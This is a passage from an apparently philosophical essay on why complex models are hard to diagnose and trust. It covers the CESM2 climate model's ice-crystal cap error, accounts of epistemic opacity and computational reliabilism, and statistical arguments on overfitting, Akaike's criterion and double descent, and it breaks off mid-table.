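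Zhu and colleagues (*Assessment of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, 2021) tested the climate model CESM2 on the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, when the air contained much less carbon dioxide. The model simulated a world more than 11 °C colder than before industrialisation, whereas physical evidence from the period suggests a cooling of about 5.6 °C (range 4.4 to 6.8 °C). The researchers concluded that the model's climate sensitivity was probably too high and suspected that its simulation of clouds was the cause.

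*LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2* (2022) looked for the cause by replacing one new cloud scheme at a time with its older version. Its ice-age simulations used a coarser grid to save computing time, and each ran for 100 years, which was too short for the unmodified model to finish cooling.

| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age temperature change (°C) | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide (°C) |
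|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −9.0 | 6.1 |
| Older turbulence scheme | −8.9 | 6.2 |
| Older scheme for droplets and crystals | −6.3 | 4.3 |
| Older scheme for ice formation | −5.9 | 3.8 |
| All cloud schemes older | −6.3 | 3.7 |
| Cap on ice crystals removed | −6.9 | 5.0 |
| Shorter time step | −8.2 | 4.8 |
| Cap removed and shorter time step | −6.4 | 4.0 |

These tests almost completely ruled out the turbulence scheme and pointed to ice and droplets. Scientists can therefore narrow down the source of an error even in a model with over a million lines of code.

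The tests also show that an error can't always be divided among the parts of a model. Restoring the older ice formation scheme lowered the sensitivity by 2.3 °C, and restoring the older scheme for droplets and crystals lowered it by 1.8 °C. Those effects add up to 4.1 °C, yet restoring all the older cloud schemes lowered it by only 2.4 °C. Either replacement alone removed most of the excess, because the excess depended largely on the two newer schemes acting together. Lenhard and Winsberg want to know how much each part contributes, but in such a case there may be no single answer, even for someone who understands every part.

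### What the repair changed

The researchers traced much of the problem to a cap on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Programmers had added the cap to an earlier version of the model, which calculated clouds at long time intervals and would otherwise have formed too many crystals. CESM2 had a new formula for ice formation, but nobody had updated the cap to allow for it. Its clouds could gain ice but not enough additional crystals, so the crystals grew too large and fell out. As the air warms, ice in a cloud can turn into liquid droplets, which reflect more sunlight and limit the warming. A cloud with too little ice limits the warming less.

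Removing the cap brought the ice-age temperature much closer to the evidence but created a new error: clouds in parts of the northern hemisphere had roughly ten times as many ice crystals as observers have measured. The cap had been hiding a fault in the timing of the calculation. When the researchers also shortened the time step from 600 to 75 seconds, the crystal numbers fell to more plausible levels. As in the multiplication example, they had to make both changes to get a good result.

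The repaired model has a sensitivity of about 4 °C and simulates an ice age acceptably. It matches satellite observations of cloud cover more closely, but matches the clouds' effect on sunlight slightly less closely. The researchers retuned two parameters and added a new, looser cap on ice crystals. They could not fully explain why a shorter time step makes the clouds amplify warming less.

*Perturbing parameters to understand cloud contributions to climate change* (2023) reports that changes in clouds trap an extra 0.56 watts per square metre for each degree of warming in the default version and 0.36 in the repaired version. Some of the fall may be due to other differences between the simulations, which assumed the atmosphere of different years. The repaired version still had an excessive contribution from rising high clouds.

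Another study casts doubt on whether the cap made the clouds worse. *On the links between ice nucleation, cloud phase, and climate sensitivity* finds that CESM2's faulty treatment of ice formation produces a more realistic mixture of ice and liquid than a corrected one does. When its researchers made the global mixture match satellite observations, clouds strongly amplified warming under either treatment. The finding about the mixture conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' report that their repaired model matched satellites better, although their version also included a shorter time step and retuning. If the study is right, the repaired model may simulate the ice age correctly partly because new errors offset old ones.

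In *Fixing High-ECS Models*, the philosopher Castillo Brache (2022) considers how scientists could repair climate models that warm strongly in response to carbon dioxide, if the models' parts are as entangled as Lenhard and Winsberg claim. She concludes that replacing parts one at a time does much to overcome this holism but has limits, because a change to how a model represents clouds might work only because something elsewhere in the model compensates for it. For example, a model that warms too much in response to carbon dioxide can still match past temperatures if it also cools too much in response to aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air.

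There is some evidence of such an offset in CESM2. Hannay (2026), in *The path towards CESM3 and status of coupled simulations*, puts the effect of aerosols in CESM2 at −1.6 watts per square metre, compared with an estimate of −1.01 ± 0.23 from a range of models. In development versions of its successor, CESM3, the effect is −0.7. CESM3 also has a lower climate sensitivity, which Hannay attributes to removing the cap and to other improvements in the same cloud scheme. The developers made these changes together, so this result does not show how much removing the cap contributed.

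The error may also have escaped notice because it made little difference to simulations of the past century. In *Is the High ECS in CESM2 Degrading Transient Climate Change Projections*, Duffy, Simpson and colleagues (2025) found that repairing the cloud scheme barely changed the simulated climate of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. A model can therefore contain a serious error and still be suitable for its most common use. The finding also weakens, at least for this century, Zhu and colleagues' earlier conclusion that CESM2 probably projected too much future warming. Duffy and colleagues advise more care with simulations that run beyond 2100, and they suggest using the repaired version for the distant past.

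Climate scientists have since made the ice-age test more routine. The evaluation suite *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) requires a simulation of the last ice age, partly because of what such a simulation revealed about CESM2. The test evaluates the model as a whole, as Lenhard and Winsberg would expect, but the CESM2 result gave the researchers a reason to examine the model's parts.

### Whether the comparisons are to blame

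O'Loughlin rejects the explanation that climate models are too complex to diagnose. He points out that Lenhard and Winsberg admit that scientists tracked down some errors. He also considers their standard of analytic understanding unclear, because a critic could always ask whether clouds caused 50% or 100% of an error. He argues that their evidence does not match their conclusion, because the conclusion is about individual models and the evidence comes from projects that compared dozens of them.

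He attributes much of the difficulty to the comparisons between models. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed changing no more than one thing in a model at a time in order to understand cause and effect. The project begun in 1989 involved 31 groups whose models differed in many ways at once. Knowledge of how each group had built and tuned its model mostly stayed with that group. Even if every team had understood its own model perfectly, nobody could easily have explained why two teams' results disagreed.

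Researchers in that project nevertheless diagnosed some errors. One team calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry to balance each of 15 atmosphere models. In some models the heat flowed north across much of the southern hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. The team suspected the clouds and replaced their simulated effect on radiation with observed values, and the heat then flowed the right way. This traced the error to the treatment of clouds but did not identify the faulty formula in each model.

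Scientists can sometimes even say how much each process contributes. The US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory has two related models whose climate sensitivities differ by 0.7 °C. The laboratory's *Quantifying Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity to Atmospheric Chemistry and Composition Representations* (2026) attributes 0.1 to 0.3 °C of the difference to each of five processes, including some involving dust and ozone. Together the five account for 0.4 to 0.6 °C. This achieves much of what Lenhard and Winsberg thought out of reach, but it explains only the difference between two closely related models, not the error in either.

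O'Loughlin seems right that the comparison projects cannot show that individual models are beyond diagnosis. But a single model can be very hard to diagnose, as the developers of CESM3 found when the simulated Labrador Sea, between Canada and Greenland, kept freezing over. According to Hannay, this happened in 30% of their development runs, sometimes after 20 simulated years and sometimes after 200, so a run that had not frozen might just have been too short. The developers eventually found that one formula for ocean mixing was too strong in very deep layers of water, which trapped heat below and kept the surface cold enough for ice to grow.

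They solved the problem partly by switching the formula off in the Labrador Sea. They had found a physical explanation for an error in a very complex model, contrary to the stronger version of Lenhard and Winsberg's claim. But an exception for one sea is the kind of local patch that Lenhard warns about, and future developers will have to remember why it is there.

The two sides have since moved closer together. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, written with Gramelsberger and Parker, Lenhard allows that modellers often acquire a feel for which adjustments will produce which behaviour. He calls this pragmatic understanding and considers it weaker than deriving the behaviour from known principles. O'Loughlin similarly argues that scientists have a working knowledge of their models that they seldom put into words. Such knowledge can help modellers guess where an error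 is, but they still need a test to confirm the guess.

### Whether better software would help

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, blames poor software engineering for errors that are hard to trace. The philosopher Paul Humphreys attributes the opacity of simulations to the limits of human minds, but Newman replies that nobody needs to follow every path through a well-designed program, because its modules let programmers recognise and correct errors locally. When programmers take short cuts to get a system working, they incur what engineers call technical debt, which leaves them or their successors with more errors and maintenance later.

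Newman supports this with a study of a large program that had gone through many releases. Defects that spanned more than one component took over 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within a single component. They were also six to eight times as likely to persist from one release to the next. The study is good evidence that poor modularity makes errors harder to remove, but it covers one program and cannot show that climate modellers could have avoided the problem.

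Lenhard partly agrees. He writes that nothing in principle prevents programmers from keeping their code clean, and blames patches on deadlines, changing requirements and borrowed software. The cap in CESM2 fits Newman's account well, since it went wrong when programmers changed one part of the cloud scheme but not a related part. A written record of the assumption behind the cap, or an automatic check of it, might have helped them catch the error before the model's release.

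Better engineering would help less with tuning. In the multiplication example, a programmer could put each factor in its own module, document it fully and show that the code does exactly what its designers intended, and the program would still calculate 3 × 2. To find the error, someone would have to measure one of the factors separately, but many parameters in a cloud scheme don't correspond to anything measurable.

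## What it means for a computation to be opaque, and whether reliability is enough

Humphreys and Newman disagree about whether better engineering can prevent opacity, but the word "opacity" covers two problems. A calculation may be too long for anyone to check, or a person may check all of it and still not understand why it gave its result. Other philosophers reply that people can trust a result without checking or understanding the calculation if a reliable process produced it.

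### Humphreys's two definitions

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. The process is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements.

A swinging pendulum, an example from San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, can illustrate both definitions. No simple formula gives the position of a pendulum that swings widely, so a computer works it out in small steps. For a pendulum one metre long, each step is

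new speed = speed − 9.81 × sin(angle) × time step

new angle = angle + new speed × time step

Calculating ten seconds of swinging in steps of a thousandth of a second takes 10,000 steps. Someone who has seen only the final position knows almost none of those steps, so the calculation is opaque to them. But at one minute per step, they could check a print-out of the whole calculation in about a month of full-time work, so it is not essentially opaque.

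The same check would take one person more than 80 years if each step were a millionth of a second, so the calculation is essentially opaque to any individual. A hundred people could divide the print-out and finish within a year, but Humphreys says that most simulations are beyond even a group. A modern processor performs at least a billion operations a second, and one person checking one operation a minute without sleep would need about 1,900 years to check a single second of its work.

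Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds that the person responsible for a decision must be able to survey the steps in time. By that standard, even the 10,000-step calculation is opaque to someone who needs the answer today.

### Degrees and sources of opacity

San Pedro argues that opacity is a matter of degree. The pendulum calculation becomes less opaque to a person who works through the print-out, and at any moment it may be more opaque to one person than another. Essential opacity also has degrees, but a person's abilities set a minimum that study cannot lower.

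Scientists can reduce opacity further by changing the calculation. For small angles, measured in radians, the sine of an angle is almost equal to the angle itself. If a physicist replaces one with the other, the problem has an exact solution:

angle after t seconds = starting angle × cos(3.13 × t)

This one line replaces all the steps, and anyone who knows calculus can check where it comes from, but it has a narrower range of use. The formula gives 2.01 seconds for every swing, there and back. That is only 0.2% too short for a pendulum released at 10 degrees, but 15% too short for one released at 90 degrees, which takes 2.37 seconds. San Pedro accepts that scientists can rarely simplify a complex system this far. He also considers the objection that expert knowledge only moves the opacity elsewhere, since the simplification may itself be opaque.

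Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from people's limits and wouldn't change if those limits did. A possible example is a simulation that draws random numbers from electrical noise and doesn't save them. Afterwards, nobody could work out why one run differed from another, even with unlimited time, memory, training and help. A programmer could prevent this by saving the numbers, or by using a random number generator with a fixed starting point, as microgpt does.

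### Checking every step without understanding the result

Humphreys does not specify which elements of a process are relevant, and Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that this leads to a dilemma. If the relevant elements are the pendulum's positions at one-second intervals, there are only ten, and anyone can read them in the output. If they are millions of separate multiplications, it is doubtful that all of them are relevant.

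In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) make the definition more precise by treating a calculation as an argument for its result. The calculation is opaque to a person who cannot obtain and check every step of that argument. By this standard, a program that only prints "hello world" is transparent to a programmer who knows how the processor's circuits work.

Beisbart considers this definition clearer but still too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation but may still be unable to explain its result. She knows, for example, that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but not necessarily that the first value caused the second. She also can't necessarily work out what would have happened if one computation had gone differently.

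He therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. On this view, understanding includes being able to infer how the result would change if the model or its inputs were slightly different. For example, one version of the British Met Office's climate model predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Its users know the model's main equations and starting conditions, but they would find it extremely difficult to work out which change to the cloud formulas would give 0.32 metres instead.

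They could find out by trying different formulas and running the model again. Beisbart replies that this takes a great deal of computing time, so the inference remains difficult. But if opacity depends partly on how long the runs take, a faster computer would seem to make the model less opaque even if nobody had learned anything about it. A better answer is that repeated runs show what a change does but not why, which was also Bonini's difficulty with his simulated firm.

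Both kinds of opacity can occur without much complexity. The pendulum model has only two short equations, but if the steps are small enough, no one could check the calculation unaided. The proof that four colours are enough for any flat map raised a similar problem, because it relied on a computer to check more than a thousand configurations.

Each step of Conway's Game of Life is easy to check, but the outcome can be hard to predict. The game is a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down. A patient person could verify this with pencil and paper, but nobody could have guessed that number from the rules. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary pattern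 will eventually die out.

A calculation with a huge number of parts can also have an easily understood result. The sum of a billion payments is too long to check by hand, but anyone can see that raising one payment by £100 raises the total by £100, because the payments do not interact.

| Computation | Can a person check every step? | Can a person foresee the effect of a small change? |
|---|---|---|
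| Pendulum formula for small swings | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of a billion payments | No | Yes |
| Five-cell pattern in the Game of Life | Yes, in a few weeks | No |
| Climate model | No | Rarely, without another run |

The argument for simplicity is about whether people can foresee and explain errors, so the last column matters more to it. The number of steps and the length of the program are both poor guides to that column.

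### Trusting a reliable process

If people must check every step before they are justified in believing a result, they should believe hardly any simulation. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion with a theory they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it results from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine that reliably makes good coffee and so will probably make a good cup tomorrow, unlike a bad machine that made one good cup by luck. Under computational reliabilism, scientists are justified in believing a reliable simulation's results even if they cannot follow its steps.

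Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with the real world. A programmer could verify the pendulum program by giving it a very small swing, for which the answer is known, and validate it by filming a real pendulum.
- Robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways give the same result.
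- The past successes and failures of the techniques used to build the simulation.
- The judgement of experts, who choose the assumptions and know what range of results to expect.

Durán and Formanek do not consider these sources equally strong. Expert judgement is weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, but climate scientists have to rely on it more than others do, since validation data are scarce. Durán and Formanek also require reasons to think that each source is reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

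Durán and Formanek's example of robustness shows how much these sources depend on each other. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one following individuals and the other following whole populations, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though in the second 5 to 10% more of the population was infected. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as good reason to believe the timing. But both simulations started from the same conditions, so an error in those conditions could have shifted both peaks together, and only a comparison with a real epidemic would rule that out.

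The theory still strengthens the case against premise 6 of the argument for simplicity, because it gives people a reason to trust a model whose errors they cannot explain. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. He argues that people can justify trusting an algorithm by pointing to tests, expert skills and research practices outside it, without revealing its internal workings.

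### When the record no longer applies

A process that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in similar ones. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a method that has succeeded in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one. The theory is therefore weakest under distribution shift, when a model is applied to cases unlike those in its record. CESM2 had a good record on the twentieth century but failed on the ice age, and weather models trained on past data face the same risk in unfamiliar weather.

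The pendulum shows what an explanation can add to a track record. Suppose someone has used the small-swing formula a thousand times for swings of up to 5 degrees, and it has always worked. They couldn't tell from those results that the formula will fail at 90 degrees. Someone who knows the derivation can predict the failure without testing wide swings, because the derivation treats the angle in radians as equal to its sine, and at 90 degrees the angle is 57% larger.

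Without an explanation, it can be hard even to say which new cases count as similar. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan discusses a neural network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Its developers trained it mainly on white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin tones. Suppose such a network is right for 95% of patients with light skin and 60% of patients with dark skin. If 98% of the patients in its record have light skin, its overall accuracy is 94%. In a clinic where half the patients have dark skin, its accuracy falls to about 78%, although the network is unchanged.

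Researchers could discover this problem by counting the errors for each skin tone separately, without any explanation of how the network works. But they would first have to suspect that skin tone mattered, and photographs also differ in lighting, camera and angle. Sullivan mentions a network that distinguished dogs from wolves partly by the snow in the background. Researchers who know this can predict that the network will have trouble with a dog in the snow. An explanation is most useful when nobody can test the new conditions in advance, or when there are too many to test them all.

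Reliability may also fail to settle a disagreement over a single case. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor who disagrees with a machine learning system. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but most experts are unwilling to call the systems outright superior, so the paper concludes that the theory cannot yet resolve such disagreements.

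Knowing whether a system or a doctor is more reliable is of limited help when they disagree. Suppose the system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and the doctor 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the system is right in 13.5% of cases and only the doctor in 8.5%, so when they disagree, the doctor is right 39% of the time. Always siding with the system would still work better than always siding with the doctor, but people might do better than either rule if they could examine the reasons on each side.

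Defenders of reliabilism can apply their theory to the doctor and the system together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes that complementarity, in which a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, should count as evidence of reliability. It also counts practices that keep systems open to correction, such as stress tests and expert debate. This is reasonable, since a stress test can expose a weakness that ordinary use has not yet revealed. However, a team's record is as vulnerable to distribution shift as a system's.

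### Three kinds of transparency

Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a record of success is not enough, because scientists also need some transparency to explain what they find and to detect results that the computer has produced by mistake. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. If a neural network chose which ones to keep, nobody could later check whether it had been right to discard the others. Physicists could test the network on simulated collisions, but those might not include the unexpected ones they most want to find.

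Creel divides transparency into three kinds, each of which can exist without the others:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

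The division is useful because different errors call for different knowledge. Cosmic rays can alter the data stored in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons. Studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this, because both may be correct. A programmer who uses a ready-made function without knowing how it treats certain kinds of data has a structural problem, and may get a wrong number with no error message.

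In one of Creel's examples, researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, did the same calculation with two standard cosmology programs and got different results. The comparison revealed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Creel uses the case to show that errors can hide in opaque software with a good reputation. The case also supports Durán and Formanek, because comparing independent programs is a kind of robustness test, and the researchers didn't need to understand either program to see that something was wrong. But they did need access to the code to find and correct the errors.

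Neural networks mainly lack functional transparency. Researchers know the algorithm that trains a network, and for a small network they can trace how every unit responds to an image. But they usually don't know the algorithm the network has learned, in the sense of general rules that would explain why it classifies one image correctly and another wrongly. Like Beisbart's Susan, they could follow every step and still not understand the result.

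### Missing evidence about the world

People may also want to learn about the world from a model, and its inner workings may matter less for that purpose. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif takes up the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than not knowing how the model operates.

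She starts with a very simple model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up in separate clusters. This showed that mild preferences could produce segregated neighbourhoods, but not that they had done so in any real city. To show that, researchers needed evidence about why people actually move, which further study of the coins or the code could not provide.

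Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. The skin cancer network can add to medical understanding because doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Deep Patient learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical conditions, but little is known about why some of its predictors are associated with some of the diseases. The third network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time. Its developers suggested that this supported a theory about hormones before birth, but the network may have relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles. Sullivan concludes that how much each network explains depends on the evidence behind it.

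The comparison shows that opacity does not always prevent understanding, but Schelling's model differs from a neural network because everyone knew its rule, so researchers knew which preferences to ask people about. With a network, they may first have to find out which patterns it uses before they can test whether those patterns matter in the world. Deep patient was surprisingly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that it relied partly on how often doctors had ordered tests, which is little help in predicting a disease they screen for routinely. The errors alone were enough to raise this suspicion, but confirming it would require more experiments or a look inside the network. Sullivan allows for some of this, since she says that people need at least a general idea of how a model works.

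Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan exaggerates how much machine learning models explain. Jensen regards them as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in data without giving their causes. Such a model already has a good empirical link to the world, but we don't know what mechanism produces the regularity. She calls this mechanism uncertainty. Her account fits deep patient better than the comparison with Schelling does, because deep patient had plenty of data but no proposed mechanism, the reverse of Schelling's model.

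Sullivan gives opacity a larger role in a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. She argues that the harm a mistake could cause affects how much opacity people should accept, and that riskier uses require stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency within it.

Even her earlier claim offers little help with a model's errors. She accepts that hidden workings can prevent people from understanding how the model itself operates. A doctor who asks why the skin cancer network missed a particular tumour is asking about the network, and research on moles will not answer that question.

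## Overfitting and the statistical case for simple models

A model with many adjustable parameters can fit both the underlying pattern in its data and the chance features of that data. Those chance features will not recur in new cases, so fitting them makes the model's predictions worse. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it is a reason to prefer simple models regardless of whether anyone can understand them.

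### Fitting curves to five points

Suppose y always equals x, but each measurement of y is off by 1 in a random direction. An analyst who does not know the rule measures y at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and gets 2, 1, 2, 5 and 6. The analyst then fits a constant, a straight line and curves with higher and higher powers of x. The best fit of each type is the one with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), the sum of the squared vertical distances between the curve and the points.

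| Curve | Coefficients | RSS | Prediction at x = 6 (truth: 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 18.8 | 3.2 |
| Straight line | 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | −3.0 |

An extra term cannot make the best fit worse, because the analyst could set its coefficient to zero. The quartic passes through all five points, but its prediction at x = 6 is off by 9, compared with 0.8 for the line. Overfitting does less harm between the measured points. At x = 4.5, for instance, the line gives 5.0 and the quartic gives 6.2.

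Writing each prediction at x = 6 in terms of the five measurements shows what went wrong:

line: −0.4y₁ − 0.1y₂ + 0.2y₃ + 0.5y₄ + 0.8y₅

quartic: y₁ − 5y₂ + 10y₃ − 10y₄ + 5y₅

An error of 1 in the fourth measurement changes the line's prediction by 0.5 and the quartic's by 10. The variance of each prediction is the sum of the squares of these multipliers across all the measurements, which is 1.1 for the line and 251 for the quartic. Neither prediction is biased here, because the true rule is a straight line and a quartic can represent one, but the line's prediction would be biased if the true rule were curved.

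### Akaike's criterion

An analyst who doesn't know the true rule can still estimate how much a close fit exaggerates a model's accuracy. Take a linear regression with n points, p coefficients and noise of variance σ², and suppose the model can represent the true rule. Then

expected RSS = (n − p) × σ²

expected squared error on new measurements at the same points = (n + p) × σ²

Each coefficient fits some of the noise, which on average lowers the residual sum of squares (RSS) by σ² and raises the error on new measurements by σ². With p coefficients, the average gap between the two is 2pσ², which *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian and Hastie, 2017) calls the optimism of the RSS.

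In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a more general correction of this kind. For curves with normally distributed errors, his criterion is

score = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2 × number of parameters

A lower score is better. The parameters include the variance of the noise as well as the coefficients, so a line has three and a fifth-degree curve has seven. Suppose that an analyst fits both to 20 points and gets an RSS of 40 for the line and 34 for the curve:

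line: 20 × ln(40/20) + 2 × 3 = 13.9 + 6 = 19.9

fifth-degree curve: 20 × ln(34/20) + 2 × 7 = 10.6 + 14 = 24.6

The line scores better although it fits the points less closely. The curve would score better only if its four extra parameters cut the RSS by a third, to below 26.8. With 200 points and the same proportional drop in RSS, from 400 to 340, the curve would score better, at 120.1 against the line's 144.6. This is because the evidence that an improvement is real grows with the number of points, while the penalty per parameter stays the same.

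### Simplicity as a means to accuracy

Philosophers have long asked why a theory's simplicity should count in its favour. Many curves can fit the same points equally well, so the traditional view was that the data cannot settle the form of the curve and that scientists must appeal to simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, reply that, by Akaike's result, the data can support a choice of form if the aim is accurate prediction.

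Their argument starts from how scientists fit a family of curves, such as all straight lines, to old data and use the best-fitting member to predict new data. A more flexible family usually contains a curve that fits the old data better, but part of that improvement comes from matching noise. Akaike's result gives an estimate of that part based on the number of adjustable parameters. So if two families fit about equally well, scientists should expect the one with fewer parameters to predict better. They can expect this without believing that nature is simple, or even that the simpler theory is true.

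The same reasoning applies to theories that unify different observations. Suppose two laboratories measure ten points each. A single line for all 20 points has three parameters, while separate lines for each laboratory have five in total. The separate lines must therefore cut the RSS by at least 18% to score better. A scientist who adds a special exception to a theory must likewise show that it improves the fit by more than an extra parameter would by chance.

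Norton, in *Model Selection*, accepts the statistics but denies that they support a universal principle of parsimony. He argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the case. In curve fitting, he says, the important fact is that the measurements contain random error, and the examples from astronomy do not depend essentially on such error. The five points above support him. If the measurements had been exact, the best-fitting quartic would have been the line y = x, and the extra coefficients would have done no harm.

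### The Bayesian penalty

Bayesian statisticians compare models by the probability each one gave to the data before anyone saw them. They don't need a separate rule against flexible models, because the probabilities a model gives to all possible outcomes must add up to 1, and a model that allows for many outcomes can give only a little probability to each.

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times. In one model, the coin is fair and there are no adjustable parameters. A second model has one parameter, the chance of heads, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over those values, the probability of each number of heads from 0 to 10 is 1/11. A third model also allows any chance of heads but gives more weight to values near a half, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

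| Model | Probability of 6 heads | Probability of 9 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.205 | 0.010 |
| Any chance of heads, all equally likely | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Any chance of heads, probably near a half | 0.199 | 0.012 |

Six heads favour the fair coin over the second model by 2.3 to 1, even though a 0.6 chance of heads fits that result better than 0.5. Nine heads favour the second model by more than 9 to 1. The third model has as many parameters as the second, but its penalty after six heads is almost zero because it concentrates its probability on coins that are close to fair. The Bayesian penalty therefore depends on how widely a model spreads its probability, and the number of parameters can be a poor guide to that spread.

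*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that a well-known example in Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook has obscured this point. In the example, Bayesian comparison chooses a polynomial of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes this result to the assumption that the coefficients of high and low powers are likely to be equally large. If Bishop had assumed that the coefficients of higher powers were likely to be smaller, the same method could have favoured a polynomial of arbitrarily high degree.

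### When parameter counts mislead

The number of parameters can be a misleading measure of flexibility even in a tiny model. Janson and colleagues consider an analyst who has measured two quantities but wants to use only one parameter. The analyst uses the larger measurement as the estimate for that quantity and estimates the other as zero, since that fits the data best. Statisticians often measure flexibility by effective degrees of freedom, which are half the optimism of the fit divided by the variance of the noise. In ordinary regression they equal the number of coefficients. But when both true values were 10,000 and the noise had a variance of 1, a simulation of the one-parameter rule gave about 5,630 degrees of freedom.

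The number is so high because the analyst always drops the smaller measurement, so the error from predicting zero for it looks slightly smaller than it will be on new data. The difference is tiny compared with the rule's total squared error of about 100 million, but large compared with the noise. Janson and colleagues conclude that degrees of freedom can correspond very poorly to a model's complexity. They found a milder form of the problem in a more realistic regression with 50 observations and 15 variables, although they tried a few data sets before finding a clear case.

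Large neural networks pose the opposite problem because they can predict well despite having an enormous number of parameters. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. In its general form, Akaike's score is twice the number of parameters minus twice the natural logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, and lower scores are better. A model that guesses at random has no parameters and scores 2 × 50,000 × ln 10 = 230,259. A network with 1,558,026 parameters scores at least 3,116,052, even if it fits every picture perfectly.

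By this score, random guessing would be far better than a network of this size. Yet Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, report that such a network can classify over 90% of new pictures correctly, against 10% for guessing. This means that nobody should apply Akaike's penalty to such a network, but it does not refute his result, which assumes many more observations than parameters.

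Wilson describes a well-known 2016 experiment in which similar networks perfectly fitted random labels on photographs. The same networks predicted well when trained on the real labels. The network's success therefore cannot be due to an inability to memorise, and theories based on a model's ability to fit random labels cannot explain it.

### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) made an influential attempt to reconcile these results with the textbooks. They trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model computed a weighted sum of randomly chosen wave-shaped functions of the image, called features, and learned only the weights.

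At first, the error on new images followed the textbook curve, falling and then rising as the number of features grew. It peaked at 10,000 features, just enough for the model to fit every training image. Researchers call this point the interpolation threshold, and here the model could not classify new digits. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues called the whole pattern double descent.

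They found a similar pattern in ordinary neural networks with one hidden layer. With 4,000 training images and ten possible digits, the threshold was 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, also showed the pattern, so it is not limited to neural networks.

Linear regression produces a double descent that anyone can calculate. Suppose that an outcome with a variance of 1 depends on 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, and that an analyst has 100 examples without measurement error. The analyst uses only the first p features. If many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, the analyst chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Let S be the share of the outcome's variance that comes from the features in use. The expected squared error on new cases is

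(1 − S) × 99/(99 − p), if p is below 99

S × (1 − 100/p) + (1 − S) × (p − 1)/(p − 101), if p is above 101

The table gives the error for two cases. In one, all the features matter equally. In the other, the first ten account for half the variance and the remaining 990 share the other half.

| Features used | Error if all features matter equally | Error if ten features account for half |
|---|---|---|
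| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 0.97 |
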